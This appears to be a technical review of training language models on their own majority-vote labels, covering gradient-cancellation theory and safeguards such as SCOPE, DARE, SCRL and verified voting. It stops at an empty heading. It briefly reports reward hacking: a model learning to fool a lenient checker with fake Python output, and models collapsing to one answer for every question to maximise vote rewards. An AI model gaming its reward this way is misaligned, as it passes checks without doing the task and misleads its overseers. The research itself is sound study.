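In their chart study, Khanbayov and Kurban found that accuracy fell even though the voting was not repeated. They drew each of 250 charts in eight styles and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer a question about every version. They then fine-tuned the model for three passes on its own majority answers. The training charts were bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. To test the model on chart types it had not trained on, they used another 100 charts, made up of pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis.

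The experiment consisted of five runs, three on one set of charts with different random seeds and one on each of two other sets. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy across these runs, in percentage points.

| Answer | Chart types used in training | New chart types |
|---|---|---|
| Vote across eight drawings | −3.6 to −21.2 | −10.4 to −27.2 |
| One drawing | fell in three runs, rose by 0.6 and 1.0 in two | −8.4 to −18.8 |

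In every run, accuracy under voting fell and agreement on the new chart types rose. On some types where the majority had often been wrong, particularly scatter plots, the model gave its wrong answers more consistently. Agreement also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the chart types used in training.

The direction of the result is consistent, but its size varies widely, and all five runs used the same model and fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning on only 250 charts might have caused some of the loss, and a comparison with gold labels would show whether it did. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method applied to natural images. Khanbayov and Kurban don't regard their result as a refutation, and suggest that the method works only where agreement already tracks correctness closely.

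### Fixed pairs and renewed labels

When the set of preference pairs is fixed, all the votes come from the starting policy, so a wrong answer that becomes more common during training doesn't produce more wrong labels. Training can still make that answer more probable, as it did for the charts.

Shafayat and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with labels that stay the same throughout training. They stored the majority answers of the untrained model, then trained it on newly sampled solutions and rewarded those that matched the stored answers. Training was much more stable than when the labels were renewed at every step, and it reached about the same accuracy. The model could no longer get high rewards by giving every question the same answer, because the stored answers differ from one question to the next. The result casts some doubt on the value of renewing labels, which Zuo and colleagues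 credit with taking models beyond the accuracy of their own first votes.

As a compromise, the method described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) can take its labels from a moving average of the policy's recent versions, so that the labels change slowly.

Fixing the labels is not enough to prevent collapse if the policy keeps training on old solutions. He et al. sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates without sampling any more. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. DPO on stored pairs also trains on old responses, but it uses a different loss, so it may not collapse in the same way. The experiment is still a reason to check accuracy during training, even when the labels are fixed.

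A frozen reward model offers a different kind of protection. It scores each response separately, so a policy can't raise its reward just by making its samples agree. The reward model will keep rewarding any mistake that it was trained to score highly, but it doesn't get worse as the policy changes.

Repeated rounds of DPO renew the labels, but not continuously. Prasad and colleagues took a new vote only once per round and stopped after three rounds. The sharpening formula suggests that more rounds would strengthen wrong majorities further. But the limits of about 1,000 steps and a few hundred problems come from training with the majority-vote reward, and may be quite different for preference pairs. Any method that draws new samples risks losing correct answers, because an answer that no longer appears can't win a later vote.

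## Why can training on wrong votes still help?

He et al. drew 64 samples per problem from the raw Qwen3-1.7B model and picked 32 problems from DAPO-17k on which a wrong answer won more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on them with the majority-vote reward. In a few early steps, one or two of the majority votes were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

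In a related experiment, the model was trained on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with rewards for certainty instead of votes. On all six, the sample with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had also learned to solve those two when trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them.

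The sharpening formula treats each question separately, so it can't explain a gain on other questions. He et al. suggest that sharpening carries over to new problems and helps wherever the model's confidence already matches correctness. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang instead propose that most label errors cancel when training combines many prompts.

### How errors cancel in a batch

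A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction of change that would most increase the reward. GRPO computes a gradient for each prompt, adds up the gradients for a batch, and changes the parameters once, so every prompt affects the model's answers to all the others. Wilson and colleagues found that with 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the damage depends on how the errors from many questions add up.

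Leaving the appetizer out of a restaurant bill and misreading a triangle are unrelated mistakes, so rewarding them should push the model's parameters in unrelated directions. Correct solutions to different problems have more in common, so their effects add up. Similarly, if you take 100 steps in random directions, you typically finish about 10 steps from the start, but if you take them all north, you finish 100 steps away.

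Most rewards can also be right when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer wins with three votes out of ten, the correct answer gets one vote, and the other six samples give various wrong answers. The three majority samples are wrongly rewarded and the correct one wrongly earns nothing, but the other six also earn nothing, which is right because their answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that at the start of one *TTRL* run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

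### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update from gold labels and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority votes on the same samples. They differ only because of prompts with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_{\perp}$$

*Shrinkage*, $\lambda$, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. It slows training, much as a lower learning rate would. *Misdirection*, $E_{\perp}$, is the part of the vote's update at right angles to the gold update. It moves the model in a direction that the gold update would not.

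They prove that if the errors on different prompts point in unrelated directions, misdirection becomes negligible in a large enough batch, however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, some misdirection remains at any batch size. With $R$ as the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, the result is

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

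Here $B$ is the number of prompts and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction with a wrong majority. The typical sizes of one prompt's error and gold gradient are $s_e$ and $s_g$. The average alignment between different prompts is $\rho_e$ for their errors and $\rho_g$ for their gold gradients, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. As $B$ grows, $R$ approaches zero if $\rho_e$ is zero, and otherwise approaches $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

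The table shows the angle between the two updates when half of the majorities are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, $\rho_g$ is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29° | 32° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 2,048 | 6° | 27° |

Random errors are the simplest case. If each reward $r$ flips between 0 and 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of its size without changing its direction.

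### Comparing votes with gold labels

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models before any training. They recorded the gradient of every sampled solution, then calculated the update each reward would produce. They compared the updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Even two gold updates from different sets of prompts match only partly, because most of each gradient is specific to its prompt. The cosine between vote and gold updates was therefore divided by a measure of how closely updates of each kind match across different sets of prompts. The corrected cosine estimates how closely vote and gold updates would match with unlimited prompts.

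| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, raw | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B, raw | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, assistant | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

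A true cosine can't exceed 1, but sampling noise can push the estimate above it. All five estimates are consistent with votes and gold labels pointing in the same direction on average, although the intervals for the Llama models also allow a modest difference.

For Qwen3-4B, the errors on different prompts were no more aligned with each other than the gradients from a random reward were. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update from votes would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 prompts in the comparison that had a wrong majority.

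The comparison left out prompts on which every sample earned the same gold reward, because they contribute nothing to the gold update. For Qwen3-4B, these were 92 of the 256 prompts, apparently because none of their samples was correct. Voting still rewards a wrong answer on these prompts. Including them lowered the corrected cosine only to 0.985 but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 of the size of the gold update. A single update from votes can therefore point in a substantially wrong direction even if the average direction is right.

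### Random errors and shared errors

The clearest test kept the number of errors the same and changed only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B, either at random or by a length-based rule. On every prompt, the rule withheld the reward from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. The table also includes rewards from other sources.

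| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, flipped by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, more flips by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Existing reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Length alone | not applicable | −0.415 |

Random flips left the update's direction unchanged, while the same number of flips by the length rule turned it more than 70 degrees away from gold. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the angle was slightly more than 90 degrees. The existing reward model's update was close to gold, at about 11 degrees, but the 95% interval for the cosine, 0.974 to 0.991, excludes 1. The model gives higher scores to certain kinds of response on every prompt, so a larger batch would not remove the difference.

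Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found the same pattern in full training runs. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker whose errors they could control. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended near zero. The model had learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number as the code's output.

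That checker made few errors at first, because the model seldom used the word. A measurement taken before training can therefore miss errors that the model later learns to exploit. With majority votes, the model can exploit the reward by giving every question the same answer, as it did in the collapsed runs described in the last section.

Random errors can also do more harm than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

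### Gold labels still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same mathematics problems in the same order, once with gold rewards and once with votes. Each step used 256 problems, with 16 samples per problem. After 20 steps, they drew 64 samples per problem on MATH-500.

| Measure on MATH-500 | Before | Votes | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
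| Gain in single-answer accuracy, in points | | 23.7 | 26.2 |

Training on votes produced about 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. Much of what the model learned was evidently to give its existing majority answer more often, as the sharpening account predicts.

However, 66 of the 134 hardest problems had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of those had a correct one afterwards. Random variation between samples would explain about five of those 13 changes. Only three of the other 68 majorities went from right to wrong. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

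The two updates point the same way on average, so it is unclear why training on gold labels ends so far ahead. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap. One possible cause is a small component that the errors share from one step to the next. Wilson and colleagues checked nine steps and found an average cosine of 0.03 between errors from different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold gradients. The errors built up slightly faster than random ones would, which could matter over hundreds of steps.

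They also tested old labels by relabelling the model's samples at step 20 with the untrained model's majority answers. These labels were nearly as accurate as current votes (33% right, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update, while current votes produced 98%. This favours renewing the labels during training, but Shafayat and colleagues reached about the same accuracy with stored labels. The two results may be compatible, because the first describes a single update and the second a whole run.

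### What a model learns when every label is wrong

Cancellation doesn't fully explain the result of the experiment with 32 problems. Nearly every label was wrong, and every batch contained the same 32 problems, so the same errors recurred at each step. For the same model, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the gold gradients outweighs the prompt-specific part only with more than about 43 prompts.

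A simpler explanation is that the model learned to format its answers properly. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had reported large gains with the same labels, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. After removing those, they compared training on the remaining wrong labels with training on gold labels and with rewarding the model merely for putting an answer in the required box.

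Training on only wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box, and scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on gold labels. The trained model solved more problems than the untrained one with a single attempt, but fewer when both had several attempts. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

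The model that He and colleagues trained could have gained in the same way, since a sample without a readable answer can't match the majority. They did not compare their result with training that rewards only format, so this is a guess. Some of the shared direction that Wilson and colleagues measured could also reflect formatting, since the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps of their run with gold labels.

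### Problems never solved in 32 attempts

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, present better evidence that training on a model's own consensus can go beyond formatting. Their method, *CANON*, uses neither a vote reward nor preference pairs:

1. Sample 32 solutions to a problem and find the majority answer.
2. From the solutions that reach it, pick the one to which the model gave the highest average token probability.
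3. Show this solution to a frozen copy of the model as a reference, and have the copy assign probabilities to every token in all 32 samples.
4. Train the model to match those probabilities without seeing the reference.

The samples that disagree with the majority are useful too, because the frozen copy's probabilities indicate where they depart from the reference.

Gkountouras and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant model on the 83 AMC problems without labels. Its accuracy on them rose from 66.0% to 76.5%, while *TTRL* raised it to 70.3%. Prasad and colleagues' preference pairs raised it only to 66.4%, because the 83 problems yielded 12 pairs. The samples were unanimous on 44 problems, and another 27 fell below the vote threshold.

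Before training, the model failed all 32 attempts on 12 of the AMC problems. Afterwards it solved four of those 12 at least once and still solved every problem it had solved before. On AIME 2024 it gained four problems and lost one, while on GPQA-Diamond it gained 15 and lost 16.

"Never solved" can mean "rarely solved", since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row. In a control with new samples, the model still succeeded in only eight of 320 attempts (2.5%) at ten previously unsolved AMC problems.

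A larger search makes the result more convincing. The trained model solved 78 of the 83 problems within 64 attempts, while the untrained model solved only 75, even with hundreds of attempts on the hardest ones. The two searches used different temperatures, so the comparison isn't exact.

The effect depended on what share of the votes the wrong answer received. The table pools results from three models and five benchmarks, and confident answers are those with at least half of the votes.

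| Majority before training | Cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not confident | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, confident | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 |

Wrong majorities thus did harm on average only when they were confident. Part of the gain did not depend on the reference being right, or even relevant. When the frozen copy read a solution to a different problem, accuracy on AMC still rose to 69.9%, achieving more than a third of the full gain. With an empty placeholder, accuracy was 66.6%, so the training procedure alone had little effect.

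### How this fits with the sharpening theorem

The sharpening theorem assumes that a question's majority answer never changes. In the cancellation account, the rest of a batch can overturn a wrong majority, so the two apply to different situations. A run on a single problem has no other prompts to cancel the error, and in most of He and colleagues' single-problem runs the model just became more certain of its first answer. In a large batch of varied problems, the shared direction can outweigh such errors.

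Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model trains on the same prompts often enough for their errors to accumulate. Consistent with this, Lin, Kuai and colleagues found that repeated training on the MATH-500 test questions damaged a Llama model. But repetition can't be the only cause of failure, because one of He and colleagues' runs collapsed within a single pass through 16,384 problems. Its batches of 32 may have been too small for the errors to cancel. The training runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lasted only 26 steps, too short to show whether larger batches would prevent a collapse.

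### Does the same hold for preference pairs?

Wilson and colleagues measured gradients only for reinforcement learning on mathematics, so applying their account to preference pairs is an inference. But the algebra carries over at the start of training. Before a reward model has learned anything, every score difference is zero, and each pair pushes its two scores apart equally strongly in the direction of its label. Flipping a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels again multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the same is true of the first DPO update.

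Experiments with random flips broadly support this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that reward learning followed the same trend when simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, though the fit was slightly looser. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of human-labelled pairs lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score difference shrank much faster, halving at 16% swapped labels for one model and 33% for another.

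Even when the errors were random, the scores depended more on length as the researchers swapped more labels. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, at which point the labels carried no information about which response was better.

Shared errors should persist in a reward model however many pairs it trains on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about human raters whose condition consistently shifts their judgements in one direction. If such a bias raises the chance of preferring one response from 0.50 to 0.53, a Bradley-Terry model that fits the labels exactly will score that response 0.12 higher. More labels with the same bias make that estimate more precise but don't shrink the gap.

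Pairs labelled by vote could share several errors. One misconception can decide the vote on many related questions, and majority solutions may differ from the rest in length or completeness on nearly every prompt. Developers also often train on the same pairs several times, which repeats the errors.

A wrong label might still teach something useful if the chosen response is better in other ways. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen responses come from models no stronger than it, and that the gain depends on the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. A complete solution with a wrong answer may be a better example than one that breaks off halfway. But Yao and colleagues found that when both solutions are complete and wrong, the more common answer is only slightly more likely to be the less wrong one.

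Researchers could test the inference directly by labelling the same pairs once by vote and once by gold answer, then checking whether a reward model's gradients under the two sets of labels point the same way.

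## Which safeguards reduce the harm from wrong majorities?

More samples, vote thresholds and margin weights help when a majority is wrong by chance, but none of them can detect a systematic error. Few of the newer safeguards can either. Yang and colleagues warn that the less a training signal relies on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to correlated errors.

Researchers have tested most of the newer safeguards on models trained with the majority-vote reward on unlabelled test questions, as in *TTRL*. PC-Dr.DPO, which trains on preference pairs, is an exception. "Plain voting" below means the majority-vote reward without a safeguard.

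### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If labels flip at random, and the developer knows how often, a loss can cancel the effect on average. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, $\ell(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$ the ordinary loss, and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate. The corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

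With a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the reversed-label terms cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the true labels.

A developer without gold labels doesn't know the flip rate, and the formula assumes that the rate is the same for every pair. Wang and colleagues, who separated systematic error from sampling error, point out that noise-robust losses typically treat the dataset as a whole, although some votes are much more reliable than others. On a prompt with systematic error, nearly every label is wrong, and the correction makes things worse. To make up for random flips, its gradient on every pair at the start of training is 1.67 times as large as the ordinary loss's, so the model also learns a consistent mistake faster.

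Dr.DPO, an earlier method by Wu, Xie and colleagues, doesn't need a flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the policy's current ranking, because those labels are the most likely to be wrong. Each pair's weight is proportional to $\nu^{1/\beta}$, where $\nu$ is the policy's implied probability that the chosen response wins and $\beta$ is a constant temperature. Lowering $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the pairs with the highest $\nu$.

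PC-Dr.DPO applies this weighting within each prompt and sets the temperature from the vote:

$$\beta_x = 2\,\kappa(x)$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is the share of samples that give the most common answer to prompt $x$. Suppose a prompt has two pairs, with $\nu$ at 0.6 and 0.4. Their weights are 0.56 and 0.44 when $\kappa(x)$ is 0.9, and 0.69 and 0.31 when it is 0.25. Pairs with a higher $\nu$ have smaller gradients, so this shift in weight makes the bound on the size of the update about 6% lower when $\kappa(x)$ is 0.25 than when it is 0.9.

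The effect may be even smaller in practice. The method resets the reference model to the latest policy at every step, so every pair starts with $\nu$ at 0.5 and the same weight. With a DPO constant of 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one raises $\nu$ only to 0.517.

PC-Dr.DPO also has an unusual way of choosing the pseudo-label. For each answer, it adds up how much the last update raised the log-probability of the samples that gave it, then picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows how removing each part of the method affected a three-billion-parameter Qwen model.

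| Training | AMC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 63.5% |
| Plain voting | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| PC-Dr.DPO, same temperature for every prompt | 42.0% | 72.3% |
| PC-Dr.DPO, label chosen by counting votes | 44.6% | 71.4% |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 45.8% | 73.3% |

Both parts seem to help, but the evidence is limited. The largest difference, 3.8 points on AMC, is about three of the 83 problems, and the paper gives one figure per variant. Choosing the label by the last update's effect could also favour an answer just because training has recently reinforced it.

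PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest competitor in 24 of 30 comparisons, with 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Both collapses were on AIME 2025, with models that started below 1% accuracy, and gentler updates can't prevent collapse when nearly all of a model's majority answers are wrong.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote ignores how sure the model was while it wrote each solution. *SCOPE*, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), weights the votes by this confidence. At each token, it takes the most likely candidates and averages their negative log-probabilities. This average is high when one candidate dominates, because the others are then very improbable. *SCOPE* averages these values over the tokens in each reasoning step and then over the steps, so a long routine step doesn't outweigh a short doubtful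 one.

Suppose three solutions to the restaurant problem reach 96 dollars with a confidence of 10 each, and two reach the correct 108 with a confidence of 16 each. Weighting each vote by its confidence gives totals of 30 and 32, so 108 wins. Two votes can beat three only if their average confidence is more than 1.5 times as high. Weighting can therefore overturn close votes, but rarely a large majority. It also fails if the wrong answers have equally high confidence, which is likely when the mistake is a common misconception.

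*SCOPE* also labels each subgroup of samples separately. It might divide 64 samples into eight subgroups of eight. For each subgroup, it draws a random set from all 64 samples, takes a weighted vote, and uses the winner to reward only the samples in that subgroup. When one answer has a clear lead, all eight subgroups get the same label. When the answers 96 and 108 are nearly tied, perhaps five subgroups get 96 and three get 108, so some correct solutions still earn a reward. The method picks the subgroup size automatically, balancing agreement with the labels against the variety of labels.

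The table separates the two parts on AIME 2024.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 16.5% | 47.1% |
| Confidence weights only | 16.7% | 47.9% |
| Subgroups only | 20.4% | 47.7% |
| Both | 22.5% | 52.7% |

For the smaller model, confidence weights alone improved the labels but barely improved the model's performance. In a separate analysis of that model, 25.4% of labels were right with plain votes, 29.6% with votes using a single subgroup, and 30.7% with the full method, which still left about seven labels in ten wrong. Much of the benefit evidently came from spreading the reward over several answers.

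*SCOPE* beat plain voting in 15 of 16 comparisons in its own paper. Lin and colleagues then tested it on three other models. It raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.6% on a Llama model and from 57.6% to 59.5% on Qwen3-4B, but made no real difference on Qwen2.5-7B (42.0% against 42.3%).

### Rewarding the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues' *EMPO* gives each answer a reward equal to its cluster's share of the sampled answers, instead of rewarding only the largest cluster. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also accounts for the model's uncertainty. Its method, *DARE*, divides each answer's vote count by the average entropy of the tokens in the solutions that reach it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

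In the example of ten samples, suppose the average entropy is 0.4 for the solutions that reach 1/2 and 1/4, and 0.2 for those that reach 1/3. Dividing each answer's votes by its entropy changes the five votes for 1/2 to 12.5, the three for 1/3 to 15 and the two for 1/4 to 5. The rewards are then 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, so 1/3 gets the largest reward despite being only the second most common answer.

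*DARE* adds a bonus for answers that are rare but confidently reached:

$$b = (1 - \text{cluster share}) \times (1 - \text{average entropy})$$

The bonuses here are 0.30 for 1/2, 0.56 for 1/3 and 0.48 for 1/4. So a rare answer can earn a larger bonus than the most common one even if the model was no more certain of it. The method removes answers whose rescaled share falls below a minimum, to avoid rewarding noise.

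*DARE* raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 41.5% with plain voting to 44.2% on one small Qwen model, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on another. The distribution-based reward alone, without the bonus and the minimum, beat plain voting by only 0.7 to 0.9 points on AIME 2024 and AMC, while the full method beat it by 2.3 to 4.0.

The paper's case for the distribution-based reward depends on the assumption that more probable answers are more likely to be correct. This assumption fails when the model makes systematic errors. A correct minority answer can still receive some reward, which slows its disappearance, but a mistake the model makes often and confidently receives more.

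### Penalising unlikely answers

When votes are widely scattered, it is hard to say which answer is right but easy to name several that are probably wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* uses this in a method called *SCRL*, which has separate rules for positive and negative labels:

- An answer gets a positive label only if its share is at least 0.375 and leads the next answer's share by more than 0.125.
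- An answer gets a negative label if its share is below 0.125 and the average token entropy of its solutions is at least the average for the prompt.

Suppose 32 samples split into clusters of 10, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 2. The largest share is 0.31, so no answer gets a positive label. The three smallest clusters can get a negative label, except those whose solutions have low entropy, because a rare answer may be right. The three largest clusters all receive the same reward, apart from a small adjustment for entropy. Training lowers the probability of the penalised answers without choosing among the top three, whereas plain voting would reward only the answer with 10 votes.

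The negative labels were almost always right in a test on AMC, which is unsurprising because an answer with few votes on a hard question is nearly always wrong. They still seem to matter for training. On AIME 2025, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 8.4% with *SCRL*, 2.6% with plain voting and 1.2% with *SCRL* without the negative labels. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 8.4% and 2.6% is less than two problems. On AMC, where the results are more reliable, removing the negative labels lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 37.7%, while removing the strict rule for positive labels made almost no difference.

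The strict rule did harm on Minerva, a set of problems that draw on physics, where the same model scored 29.5% with *SCRL* and 31.6% with plain voting. *SCRL* attributes this to answers that varied in numerical precision and form, which split the correct answer among several clusters and left too few positive labels. Grouping equivalent answers better might therefore help more than changing the threshold.

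*SCRL* also preserved more variety than plain voting, though not all of it. After training on AIME 2025, the model solved 60.2% of AMC problems at least once in 16 attempts with *SCRL* and 54.2% with plain voting. The untrained model solved 67.5%.

A developer could adapt the negative rule to preference pairs by taking the rejected response from a small cluster only if the model was also unsure while writing it. This might prevent some flipped pairs in which the correct answer is rare, but nobody seems to have tested it.

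### Catching correct answers before they disappear

*TTRL-Guard*, the method that Lin and colleagues built to stop correct answers from vanishing during training, watches how often each problem's majority answer changes. They call this number the *flip rate*. (This has nothing to do with flipped pairs.) It intervenes in three ways:

1. While the majority keeps changing, it reduces the reward for matching it.
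2. During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. Once a contested problem settles on one answer with a large share, it randomly skips some of the updates on that problem.

Suppose 64 samples split 30, 24 and 10 among three answers, and the most common answer has changed several times recently. Plain voting would reward only the 30. *TTRL-Guard* gives them a smaller reward and also gives some reward to the 24, which may be correct. The third rule then limits the damage if the wrong answer comes to dominate. However, the method cannot distinguish contested problems that have settled on the right answer from those that have settled on a wrong one, so the rule also skips useful updates.

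Lin and colleagues' method raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from plain voting's 42.3% to 45.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 57.6% to 59.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 24.1% to 29.2% on Llama-3.2-3B. The share of MATH-500 problems on which the Llama model got much worse during training fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Even so, the model got worse on about 33 problems for each one it learned.

The method works best when the model starts with an accuracy of 30% to 70%. Below that range, correct answers may be too rare to protect, and above it, few need protection. Its settings may also need tuning for each dataset, which is hard to do well without gold labels.

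### Asking in other words, or asking other models

Changing the question can expose mistakes that repeated sampling misses, as the experiments with redrawn charts showed. *Co-Reward*, a method by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, applies this idea to text by rewarding agreement between a model's answers to a question and its answers to a rephrased version. *Self-Harmony* also uses paraphrased questions, along with a form of self-play to check the label.

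Rephrasing a question can expose errors caused by its wording, but not errors caused by a mistaken rule that the model applies to every version. Suppose a model overlooks the appetizer when a question about a restaurant bill says "four main courses at 20 dollars", but not when the question lists each dish on its own line. The two versions then produce different majority answers, so at least one is wrong. If the model instead applies the tip only to main courses in both versions, both produce the same wrong total.

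The published comparisons of *Co-Reward* with plain voting are discouraging. In the tests of PC-Dr.DPO, *SCOPE* and *DARE*, *Co-Reward* beat plain voting in only six of 48 combinations of model and benchmark, and in one of those six, plain voting had collapsed. However, the comparisons all come from teams with competing methods, who may not have tuned *Co-Reward* as carefully as its developers would.

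Polling other models adds information that the policy lacks, but models make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement can make a wrong label look more reliable than it is.

### Checking answers by running code

A computer can check a calculation without repeating the model's usual mistakes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model translates the calculations in each sampled solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the method treats the solution as verified and counts its vote several times. Counting it five times gave the best results.

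Suppose six samples answer 96 dollars and three give the correct answer, 108. If two of the correct solutions pass the check and no others do, 108 wins with 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes. If two of the solutions that answer 96 also pass, 96 wins with 14 votes.

The verifier's verdicts were right 73% to 75% of the time, and fewer than 40% of the solutions it approved were correct. Its approval was still useful evidence, because an even smaller share of all the solutions were correct. Giving verified solutions extra votes worked more reliably than discarding all unverified ones, since discarding them loses correct solutions that the verifier wrongly rejects.

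Verified voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although it changed the label for only 5% of AIME 2024 problems and 13% of MATH-500 problems. Letting a small verifier run code, rather than only read the solutions, raised the AIME 2024 score from 18.3% to 20.8%. When the policy acted as its own verifier, two of three models kept most of the gain, so the method doesn't always need a second model.

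Three of the safeguards were tested on the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table compares their results alongside the range the three papers report for plain voting.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 15.8–16.5% | 47.3–48.9% | 72.6–73.0% |
| *DARE* | 19.8% | 50.2% | 73.6% |
| Verified voting | 20.8% | 50.9% | 74.6% |
| *SCOPE* | 22.5% | 51.2% | 76.9% |

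Outside evidence gave no visible advantage here. But the differences among the three methods are small, given that one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the papers used somewhat different settings.

The advantage was much clearer on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if A says that B is a knave, and B says that the two of them are of different kinds, then A must be the knave and B the knight. The verifier turned such statements into formal constraints, which the logic solver Z3 checked. Plain voting lowered a small model's accuracy on new puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while verified voting raised it to 78.5%. A formal check of the whole puzzle leaves less room for error than a check of a solution's arithmetic.

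Code can still repeat a misreading of the question. If a solution leaves out the appetizer, its arithmetic can still be correct: 4 × 20 × 1.2 = 96. If the verifier copies that calculation into Python, the program prints 96, which matches the wrong answer. The check catches this error only if the verifier works out from the question what the program should calculate.

### Auditing a sample against gold labels

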